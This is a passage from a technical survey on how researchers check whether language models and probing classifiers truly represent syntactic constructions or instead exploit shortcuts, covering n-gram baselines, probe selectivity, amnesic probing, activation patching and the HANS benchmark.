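"Is crying" and "who crying" never occurred in the training text, so both get the same probability, based on the frequency of "crying", and cancel out. The two pairs ending in "hurt" also cancel out. The only remaining difference is that "who is" is about nineteen times as probable as "crying is". The template put "who is" or "that is" into every grammatical question and no ungrammatical one, and these pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 correct choices.

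None of these word pairs in the training text came from a relative clause. "Who is" came from questions like "Who is in there?", and "that is" from sentences like "That is a rose." When Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns to distinguish them from these other words, the model chose correctly in only 18% of test pairs and could not decide in 46%. It also did poorly on related questions that lacked the helpful word pair: 35% correct for questions like "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?", 49% for questions with "does", and 32.5% for Dutch questions. The training texts were small (9,643 utterances for English and 21,557 for Dutch), and Kam and colleagues left open whether stronger statistical models would do better. Their result shows that success on one template was a poor guide to performance on the same construction in other wordings.

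Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested how much of two modern benchmarks, Zorro and BLiMP, could be solved by 5-gram models, which use sequences of up to five items. They trained one model on the words in speech to children and another on the part-of-speech tags, then compared both with BabyBERTa, a small relative of RoBERTa trained on the same material. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 test sets and on about a third of BLiMP's 67 (21 according to the paper's text, 23 according to its summary table). BabyBERTa was still better on average, with 79% on Zorro against 63% for the word model and 58% for the tag model. So BabyBERTa had learned something that the 5-gram models had not, but many of the test sets could not detect it.

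The handwritten rules did better than all three, averaging 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend supplementing templates with sentences that linguists wrote by hand for publications and that many native speakers have rated. Even on those sentences, a model of three-word sequences, corrected for length and word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa.

A test can also leak when its sentences share very little vocabulary. In 2019 Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen borrowed the idea of priming from psychology, where people find a sentence structure less surprising just after encountering it. They trained a neural language model a little further on 20 templated sentences of one type, such as sentences with a particular kind of relative clause. Then they measured how much less surprising 50 new sentences became for the model. The effect was larger when the new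 sentences had the same structure, which they took as evidence that the model represented that structure.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated Prasad and colleagues' experiment with an n-gram model of up to four words, and with the original network after shuffling the words in each of the 20 sentences. In both versions, six of the seven sentence types showed a larger effect for the same type. The n-gram model could have used short sequences like "that the", which only some relative clauses contain. The shuffled sentences had no word order to learn from, so the network must have used the words themselves. Prasad and colleagues had kept the overlap in vocabulary low, but they had also required every sentence to make sense. Verbs that sound natural in the same type of relative clause tend to behave alike elsewhere, so a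 language model can treat new words as similar to the old ones. Other datasets with held-out vocabulary can have the same problem.

The effects in these control experiments were smaller than the original one, so the original network may also have used some syntax. Kodner and Gupta think it more likely that word order and word similarity together produced the larger effect, but they did not test the combination. They also point out that the original study did not specify how large an effect would count as success, and that both controls would have passed.

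N-gram models are still a useful check. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark for words like "ever" that normally need a negative or similar context, reports that its n-gram models average 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. That average is a more informative baseline for a neural model's score than chance.

### Searching for leaks automatically

These checks depend on someone thinking of the right shortcut. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, automated part of the search. Their program first learns a grammar from the dataset's texts without using the labels, and parses every text with it. It then treats each subtree, a phrase together with its analysis, as a feature *Z* that a text either has or lacks, and ranks the features by their mutual information with the label *Y*:

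I(Z; Y) = Σ_z Σ_y p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

This measures how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. With base-2 logarithms and two equally common labels, the maximum is 1 bit.

The comparative correlative grammar shows why it helps to search for more than words. The feature "a comparative directly before 'the'" occurs in every positive and no negative, so it carries the full 1 bit. The word pair "bigger the" also occurs only in positives, but each half of a positive sentence has a one-in-ten chance of containing it, so it appears in 19% of positives and carries about 0.10 bits. A search over word pairs would return ten such weak cues, and someone would still have to notice what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues group high-ranking phrases that their grammar assigns to the same category, which can bring such patterns together. This might not work here, because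 a learned grammar could just as well group "the" with "two dogs" as with "harder".

In existing datasets, the method found patterns that people could name. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, 93% of the pairs in which one sentence replaced a verb with an opposite, such as "standing" with "sitting", were contradictions. A fine-tuned BERT correctly classified 99.4% of these contradictions but only 55.6% of the other pairs with opposite verbs. To test a related pattern, Friedman and colleagues inserted contrasting adjectives that should not create a contradiction, such as describing a ball as white when the other sentence mentioned black dogs. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction for at least one edit in 71% of the cases it had previously got right.

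Parsing sentence pairs with this method is so slow that the product of the two sentences' lengths, in words, had to stay below 225. The method also only lists patterns that predict the label, so a person has to decide which ones are shortcuts and which belong to the task.

### Baselines to run before making a claim

Li and Kim (2026) used careful controls in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, where they trained simple probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models. They compared each probe with one trained on shuffled labels, and also tested representations taken just before the point where the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. Probes should fail there, and theirs stayed within three percentage points of the shuffled-label result. Elsewhere, they required a margin of at least five points before calling a probe successful.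 They conclude that properties like plausibility cannot fully explain the separation.

A claim that a classifier has learned a construction needs similar support. Most of the baselines below should score close to 50% on a balanced test set. If one scores much higher, the researcher can repair the dataset or test whether the classifier depends on the cue that baseline uses. Until then, the researcher should compare the classifier's score with the best baseline's score rather than with chance.

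| Baseline | Leak it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Counts of single words | Words found mostly in one class |
| Word pairs and triples, on both training and held-out vocabulary | Adjacent words |
| Counts and pairs of part-of-speech tags | Adjacent categories, which held-out vocabulary does not remove |
| Rules based on length, punctuation or the position of one function word | Length and position |
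| The optional phrases alone, without the core sentence | Filler phrases tied to a label |
| The sentence's probability under an n-gram model, as the only feature | Implausible sentences in one class |
| The same language model and classifier, with the words of each sentence shuffled | Words and similarities between words |
| The label of the most similar training sentence | Near-duplicates across the split |
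| Only the part of the sentence before the two classes differ in grammar | Any cue that comes before the construction |
| The full classifier, leaving one template out of training at a time | Recognition of the template |

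## What a classifier on a model's internal representations shows

A probe's score depends on the dataset, the language model that produced the representations and the classifier that reads them. Even on a dataset without leaks, a high score could come from a good language model or from a classifier that learned the task by itself. Weissweiler and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by using logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They trained a separate classifier for each layer of the three language models they tested.

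### One classifier per layer

A transformer revises each token's vector in a series of layers, of which BERT large has 24. To probe one layer, a researcher runs each sentence through the fixed model and averages that layer's vectors. From this average, the logistic regression computes a probability *p* that the sentence is a comparative correlative. Training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

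−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over *N* training sentences, where *y* is 1 for a positive sentence and 0 for a negative one. The first term grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second keeps the weights small, and α sets how strongly. The researcher then measures accuracy on the test sentences and starts again with the next layer.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains the same kind of probe on six OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, but uses the last token's vector instead of the average. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence.

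The average of a sentence's word vectors can reflect word order even if only a few of the vectors change slightly. Suppose a layer adds 1 to one particular number in the vector of every "the" that follows a comparative, and changes nothing else. "The harder the two dogs shake, the longer the five mice strike" has two such words out of twelve, so the average of that number rises by 2/12, or about 0.17. In the matched negative sentence, the average doesn't change. The probe can then tell the two sentences apart just by putting a positive weight on that number.

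The same signal gets weaker as sentences get longer. The longest training sentences that the grammar allows have 23 words, which gives a rise of 0.087. A probe with a threshold halfway between 0 and 0.087 would classify every positive sentence longer than 46 words as negative, even though the layer marked both instances of "the" correctly.

### The templated sentences

Weissweiler and colleagues' classifier could separate the two word orders in all three models from the third layer on. It did best on DeBERTa, followed by RoBERTa and then BERT. They describe DeBERTa's scores as nearly perfect in all layers, but that cannot include the input vectors, because the average of those vectors is the same for both word orders.

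DeBERTa's scores were too high to show an effect of sentence length. In the earlier layers of BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy fell as sentences got longer and, to a lesser degree, as the two halves moved apart. In the last few layers, accuracy rose with sentence length instead. Weissweiler and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra material in long sentences, since the probe had trained only on short ones. They suggest that the trend reversed because the last layers concentrate on meaning, which might interfere more in short sentences. The fall could also come from the averaging, or from a probe that relies on the position of "the", but neither explains the reversal.

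These results do not rule out the adjacency rule, "positive if 'the' follows a comparative". The third layer is early for grammar. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that BERT's first layers encode word order and its syntactic abilities emerge in the middle layers. One or two layers of attention could detect the category of the word before "the".

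Early separation also occurs with sentences that aren't built from templates. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) used corpus sentences with four types of construction, so guessing would score 25%. Probes on single tokens scored about 25% at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 on. Constructions of this kind, such as "He baked her a muffin", also tend to differ in what comes right after the verb, so the probes could be using an adjacency rule here too.

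A better test uses word orders that were absent from the probe's training data. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* trained a probe to distinguish phrases like "day to day" from strings that only look similar, as in "gave milk to cats", and then tested whether it rejected rearranged phrases such as "to day day". It did, but it rejected phrases with the preposition in front only in the middle and later layers. The probe may have been responding to the bad grammar, although it was trained only on grammatical sentences.

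Researchers could run the same test on the comparative correlative. In "The harder the fight two cats", "the" still follows the comparative, so the adjacency rule accepts the string even though it is not half of a comparative correlative. If probes on the third layer also accepted it and probes on later layers rejected it, that would be good reason to think that only the later layers represent something closer to the construction.

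### Sentences from the web

Weissweiler and colleagues ran the same procedure on natural sentences. They tagged C4, a large collection of web text, for parts of speech and extracted every sentence in which "the" plus a comparative occurred twice. Then they grouped the sentences by their full tag sequence and labelled whole groups by hand, because the sentences in a group were nearly always all positive or all negative. No tag sequence occurred in both the training and test sets.

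The result was 9,710 positive sentences and 533 negative ones. With so few negatives, balancing the labels was essential but left little data to use. For each value of each feature, such as a length of 20 words, the researchers drew 10 training sentences and 5 test sentences, compared with 1,000 of each for the templated data. One test sentence can therefore move the score for a given length by 20 percentage points if the 5 sentences cover both labels, or by 10 if there are 5 for each label.

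The training sets must have been small too. If the bottom quarter of the lengths covered ten values, the probe had one or two hundred training sentences. BERT large's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, and a linear classifier with that many weights can normally fit even a random labelling of two hundred sentences, so accuracy on the training set would be uninformative. High accuracy on the test set after so few examples still suggests that the distinction is easy to read from the vectors.

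On the natural sentences, the probes beat chance even in the first layers, where they had scored about 50% on the matched templated sentences. Weissweiler and colleagues attribute this to lexical cues, since the two classes of natural sentences use different words. From the middle layers on, the probes scored 80% or more for all three models, with DeBERTa again best and BERT worst. From the fifth layer on, scores were higher on the templated sentences than on the natural ones, except for a dip in BERT around layer 10.

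Because of the lexical cues, the gain over the first layers is more informative than the gain over 50%. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), a study of similar repeated-noun phrases in Italian, measures such cues directly. It trains the same probe on FastText vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, and compares the result with those from each layer of four BERT-family models.

The simple adjacency rule cannot explain the corpus scores, because it rejects "The more she practiced, the better she became". A rule with a longer list of adjacent categories might explain them, since a comparative directly before a pronoun suggests a positive sentence ("the more she") and one directly before a noun suggests a negative sentence ("the older guys"). Weissweiler and colleagues kept each tag sequence from appearing in both the training and test data, but a new sequence can consist entirely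 of pairs seen in training. The problem is worse because they gave each tag sequence a single label, so the tags alone determine every label in the dataset.

### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score reflects what the probe itself learned rather than what the representation encodes. They argue that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input. To test for this, they built a control task for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence, whatever the context. "Run" might always be an adverb and "the" always a plural noun. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word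 by word.

They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
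| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes performed almost equally well on the real task. But the large network could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. The linear probe and the large network also made different mistakes. The network often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it could combine two clues, the final "-s" and the word's status as a name.

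Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag.

They also probed an untrained network that ran on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, only 0.3 points lower than on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6, which suggests that it relied more on word identity there. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training had taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

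*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task removes all ambiguity from language, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and a probe may look unselective just because the language model preserves word identity well.

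Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, remains a standard measure, but on templated data it can be high even when the probe uses a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, therefore goes too far for such data when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A sentence version of the control task could give each comparative a random label, but if the test comparatives did not appear in training, no probe could predict their labels. Control accuracy would be 50%, so selectivity would be the real accuracy minus 50 points, even for a probe that used the adjacency rule.

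An untrained copy of BERT would be a more useful control here. Its vectors contain information about position, but nothing that makes "harder" resemble "louder". If a probe on those vectors separated the test sentences, it would probably be relying on where "the" and the other function words appear.

### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose a different question. Instead of asking whether a representation contains a property, they ask how much it helps a classifier learn that property. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others before the data settle the matter. They treat the representation *R* and the type of probe *P* as a single model and score it by its Bayesian evidence:

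p(labels | sentences, R, P) = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | R(sentences), P) df

Here *f* stands for the probe's possible outputs. The formula averages over them, weighting each by its plausibility before training, and gives the probability that the model assigned to the correct labels in advance.

The evidence penalises flexibility. For example, ten sentences with two possible labels can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them gives the correct labelling a probability of 1/1,024. A model that spreads its probability evenly over only eight labellings, including the correct one, gives the correct one 1/8. A model too simple to produce the correct labelling gives it 0. Immer and colleagues compute the evidence for linear probes and small neural networks, and keep the best result for each representation.

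Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than trained ones, which removes the puzzle of untrained networks outperforming trained ones. The best probe was seldom linear for tasks about single words or pairs of words, and even linear probes could overfit when the penalty on large weights was too small. On two sentence-level tasks, trained representations did little better than random ones, possibly because averaging over tokens suited those tasks badly.

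Immer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure makes no assumption about how a task should be solved. A representation that makes "comparative before 'the'" easy to read would therefore score high on the comparative correlative data. The measure addresses the choice of probe but does not solve the problem with the dataset.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe shows at most that information is available in a model's representations. The language model may never use that information when it predicts words, and a new classifier trained on top of the model might rely on some other feature. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that probing gives only indirect access to what a model represents. Researchers find out what the model itself uses by changing its representations and observing the effect on its predictions.

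Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early version of this approach. They train a linear probe for some property and then remove from every vector the direction that the probe used. For a single direction *w*, the new vector is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

If *w* is (1, 1) and *h* is (3, 1), then *h*′ is (1, −1) and *w*·*h*′ is 0, so this probe can no longer tell vectors apart. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from what is left of the vectors.

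Removing any direction from a vector can make the model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The next table gives their results for the last layer of BERT base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% of them right when nothing was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
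| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered for predicting words, but phrase boundaries did not, even though a probe could find them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much a property mattered for predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, removing the boundaries did lower word-prediction accuracy by about one point.

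The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct relations back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also destroyed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) confirms that repeated projection removes the property but also makes random changes to the representations, and reports that two newer methods are more precise.

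Any method that removes a direction found by a probe has the same limitations as the probe. Removing the direction that separates "The harder the two cats fight" from "The harder two fight the cats" might remove only the information that "the" directly follows "harder". If the model's predictions then got worse, that would show only that the model uses this adjacency cue.

### Mechanisms shared between constructions

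*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses activation patching, which doesn't require a probe. A researcher runs a model on one sentence, saves the output of one component, and inserts that output while the model processes a minimally different sentence. If the prediction changes accordingly, that component carries the relevant information.

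One of their pairs was "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". In the first, "who" is already the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. The second needs another object, such as "her". Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency: "who" is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after the verb. (This kind of filler has nothing to do with the words that fill a template.) For these pairs the effect of a patch comes down to

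log [ p(right) / p(wrong) × p′(wrong) / p′(right) ]

where *p* is the model's probability before the patch and *p*′ the probability after it. "Right" is the continuation that fits the sentence the model is reading, and "wrong" is the one that fits the other sentence. If the full stop goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and "her" from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is log(6 × 2), or about 2.5.

Kumon and Yanaka tested seven constructions with a filler and a gap, and eight that allow negative polarity items such as "any" or "ever", including questions, conditionals and sentences with "no". The templates used a vocabulary of 4,275 words. As a control, they also patched sentences about capital cities, which require a fact rather than a grammatical dependency over a similar distance.

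In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the filler-gap constructions relied on the same three attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. Two were in layer 7 and one was in layer 9, counting from zero. The fillers included noun phrases ("It was the man that the boss scared") as well as words like "who", so these heads were not just responding to question words. The capital cities showed a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism for filler-gap constructions. For "any" and "ever", the important parts varied between constructions. Kumon and Yanaka think this may be because the contexts that allow these words combine grammar and meaning in different ways.

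The patching scores hardly changed on a second test set, which used entirely different words and a different template for each construction. The scores of a rival method, distributed alignment search, fell. That method learns a direction from training examples (here, 200 for each construction) and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along it, so it can overfit to a template, as a probe can. The three heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences from an annotated corpus, although all 20 were embedded questions.

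The heads might still implement a heuristic that happens to work in the templates, so Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Stronger outputs improved or maintained accuracy on the filler-gap sets, including those with gaps in other positions and over longer distances. They also helped with subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase, so the heads may track grammatical dependencies more generally. This is decent evidence against a shortcut tied to the original templates, but weaker evidence against shortcuts in general, since simple rules can solve much of BLiMP.

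### An agreement circuit outside its template

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied one phenomenon, subject-verb agreement, in more detail. In "The guard near the doctors is", the verb must agree with "guard", not the nearer noun "doctors". They used 400 pairs of sentences from this one template to look for the parts of Pythia 1B that carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

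They measure the model's preference as an agreement gap *G*, the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb. A group of parts is necessary if the gap shrinks when each part outputs its average value, and sufficient if copying the parts' outputs from the sentence with the opposite number reverses the preference:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_copied) / (G − G_opposite)

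*G*_opposite is the gap for the same two verbs when the model reads the other sentence. On new sentences from the template, *G* was 3.48 and *G*_opposite was −3.48. Averaging the outputs of the final circuit reduced the gap to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. Copying them instead changed it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons, the individual units that process a token's vector between attention steps. Ten neurons at the subject become active for plural nouns. The head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight more neurons there raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms. Yao and colleagues chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and do not regard the circuit as the whole mechanism.

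| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The guard near the doctors ..." (original template) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor ..." | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked ..." | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard ..." | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Held-out vocabulary made almost no difference. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. It also stayed between 81% and 88% when the researchers added adjectives or put a phrase in front of the sentence. But it dropped to 42% when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", although the model itself still strongly preferred the correct verb. Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons work only directly after a noun phrase, which would make part of the circuit sensitive to the grammatical category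 of adjacent words.

The Wikipedia sentences were a fairly mild test because all 80 begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, as in "The origins of Imagism are", so they resemble the original template where the circuit starts. Adding phrases and adjectives varied the subject's position more. None of these tests shows how the head picks out the subject when another noun is closer, which is the part of the problem that depends more on grammar.

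Yao and colleagues also followed the model through its training. It had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got 99.0% of the pairs right, but the mechanism kept changing. A different head carried most of the information early in training, and the number of neurons needed at the subject for half of the effect fell from about 555 to 31. At the end of training, accuracy was 94.8%. The remaining errors occurred where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject, which suggests that the model still sometimes matched the verb to the closest noun.

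## Testing for word overlap with sentence pairs

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by writing inputs for which it gives the wrong label, without having to examine the model's representations. The best-known dataset of this kind uses pairs of sentences to test whether a classifier merely checks which words the two sentences share.

### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if the hypothesis cannot be true when the premise is, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

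A classifier could label this pair correctly by identifying who paid whom, or by choosing "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The second method would also give "entailment" with "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words, but that label would be wrong.

The way people wrote the training data may have encouraged the second method. For MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to go with it. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed sentence.

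### Three nested heuristics

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe three heuristics that a classifier might learn from sentence pairs, and count the pairs in MNLI's training set that support or contradict each one.

| Heuristic | Predict "entailment" if the hypothesis is ... | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 |
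| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause in the premise's parse tree | 1,004 | 58 |

The three heuristics are nested because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken string, and every unbroken string is made of the premise's words. The first row's counts therefore include the second row's, which include the third's, so a classifier that follows the lexical overlap heuristic makes the mistakes of all three heuristics.

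On the MNLI pairs where each heuristic applies, the lexical overlap heuristic is right 89% of the time, and the other two are right about 95% of the time. The 261 pairs where lexical overlap is wrong may do little to stop a classifier from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can keep the overlap rule and add a second rule that such a negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 3,000.

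### From a template to a label

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for these heuristics. For each heuristic, the dataset has five templates where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all.

One of the contradicting templates for the subsequence heuristic is:

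The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V (not entailed)

The program might fill the two noun slots with "senator" and "lawyer", the preposition slot P with "near" and the verb slot V with "danced". The premise is then "The senator near the lawyer danced." The hypothesis, "The lawyer danced", copies the second noun and the verb. The label is "non-entailment" for any choice of words, because the verb's subject is always the first noun.

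"The lawyer danced" appears as consecutive words in the premise, so the subsequence heuristic predicts entailment. It is not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues made sure that no pair for one heuristic also fit a narrower one, so they could score the three heuristics separately.

The supporting templates include pairs like "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer". Without them, a classifier that always answered "non-entailment" would get a perfect score.

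Two controls rule out other explanations for mistakes. Given the premise "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a classifier could reject the hypothesis just because it is absurd. McCoy and colleagues therefore started from Ettinger and colleagues' vocabulary, in which any noun can be the subject or object of any verb, and checked their additions to it by hand. They also controlled for verb frames, the kinds of phrase that can follow a verb. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a classifier could get this wrong if "believed" appeared only before noun phrases in its training data. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every relevant frame.

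HANS has two labels instead of MNLI's three because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in these pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues took a classifier's highest-scoring label and counted "contradiction" or "neutral" as "non-entailment". Merging the labels before training gave similar results.

### Errors that identify the rule

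HANS is more informative than a hard test where a low average can have many causes, because a classifier that follows a heuristic must fail on particular HANS pairs. Such a classifier gets 100% of the entailed pairs right and 0% of the others, whereas one that guesses gets 50% of each. Both average 50%, so only the separate scores for each label distinguish them.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which combines words according to a parse tree; and BERT. The table shows each model's HANS score averaged over the three heuristics.

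| | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Crowdworkers | – | 75% | 77% | 76% |

Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% on HANS, and crowdworkers scored 76%. The crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, on which people from the same population had scored 92%. They did equally well on both labels, so the heuristics probably did not cause their errors. The 76% somewhat overstates their accuracy, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions.

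BERT's scores varied widely among the fifteen contradicting templates. The next table gives an example of each.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
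| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
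| | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
| | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
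| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

People also misread some of these sentences. In the fourth subsequence example, the senators are the ones who received the money, and the fifth lacks the comma that would help a reader.

BERT's score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects is harder to excuse, because BERT matches verbs to their subjects well, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that training on MNLI destroyed this ability. They conclude that the training did too little to make BERT use it for inference.

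HANS alone does not show that word overlap causes the errors. Every pair in it has complete overlap, so a classifier that answered "entailment" to any two short, plain sentences would get the same scores. Ravuru and Srivastava supplied the missing evidence with the edited MNLI pairs described earlier, where removing shared words shifted BERT's predictions. Their BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, so the 2019 result still holds for this kind of classifier. Retraining with data balanced for the shortcuts they found improved HANS accuracy by at most 12.6 percentage points.

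### Retraining on HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates to the MNLI training data. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on HANS for both labels and all three heuristics, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, because many of them depend on word order. BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed, rising from 84.1% to 84.4%.

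A model could achieve this by memorising thirty templates. For passives, BERT only needed to detect whether the premise and hypothesis begin with the same noun. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained the models five times, each time withholding six templates and testing on those six. The following BERT results are for templates that had both an entailed and a non-entailed version.

| Withheld templates | Entailed | Not entailed |
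| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase after a noun | 100% | 97% |
| Relative clause after a noun | 100% | 84% |
| "Certainly ..." and "Probably ..." | 96% | 84% |
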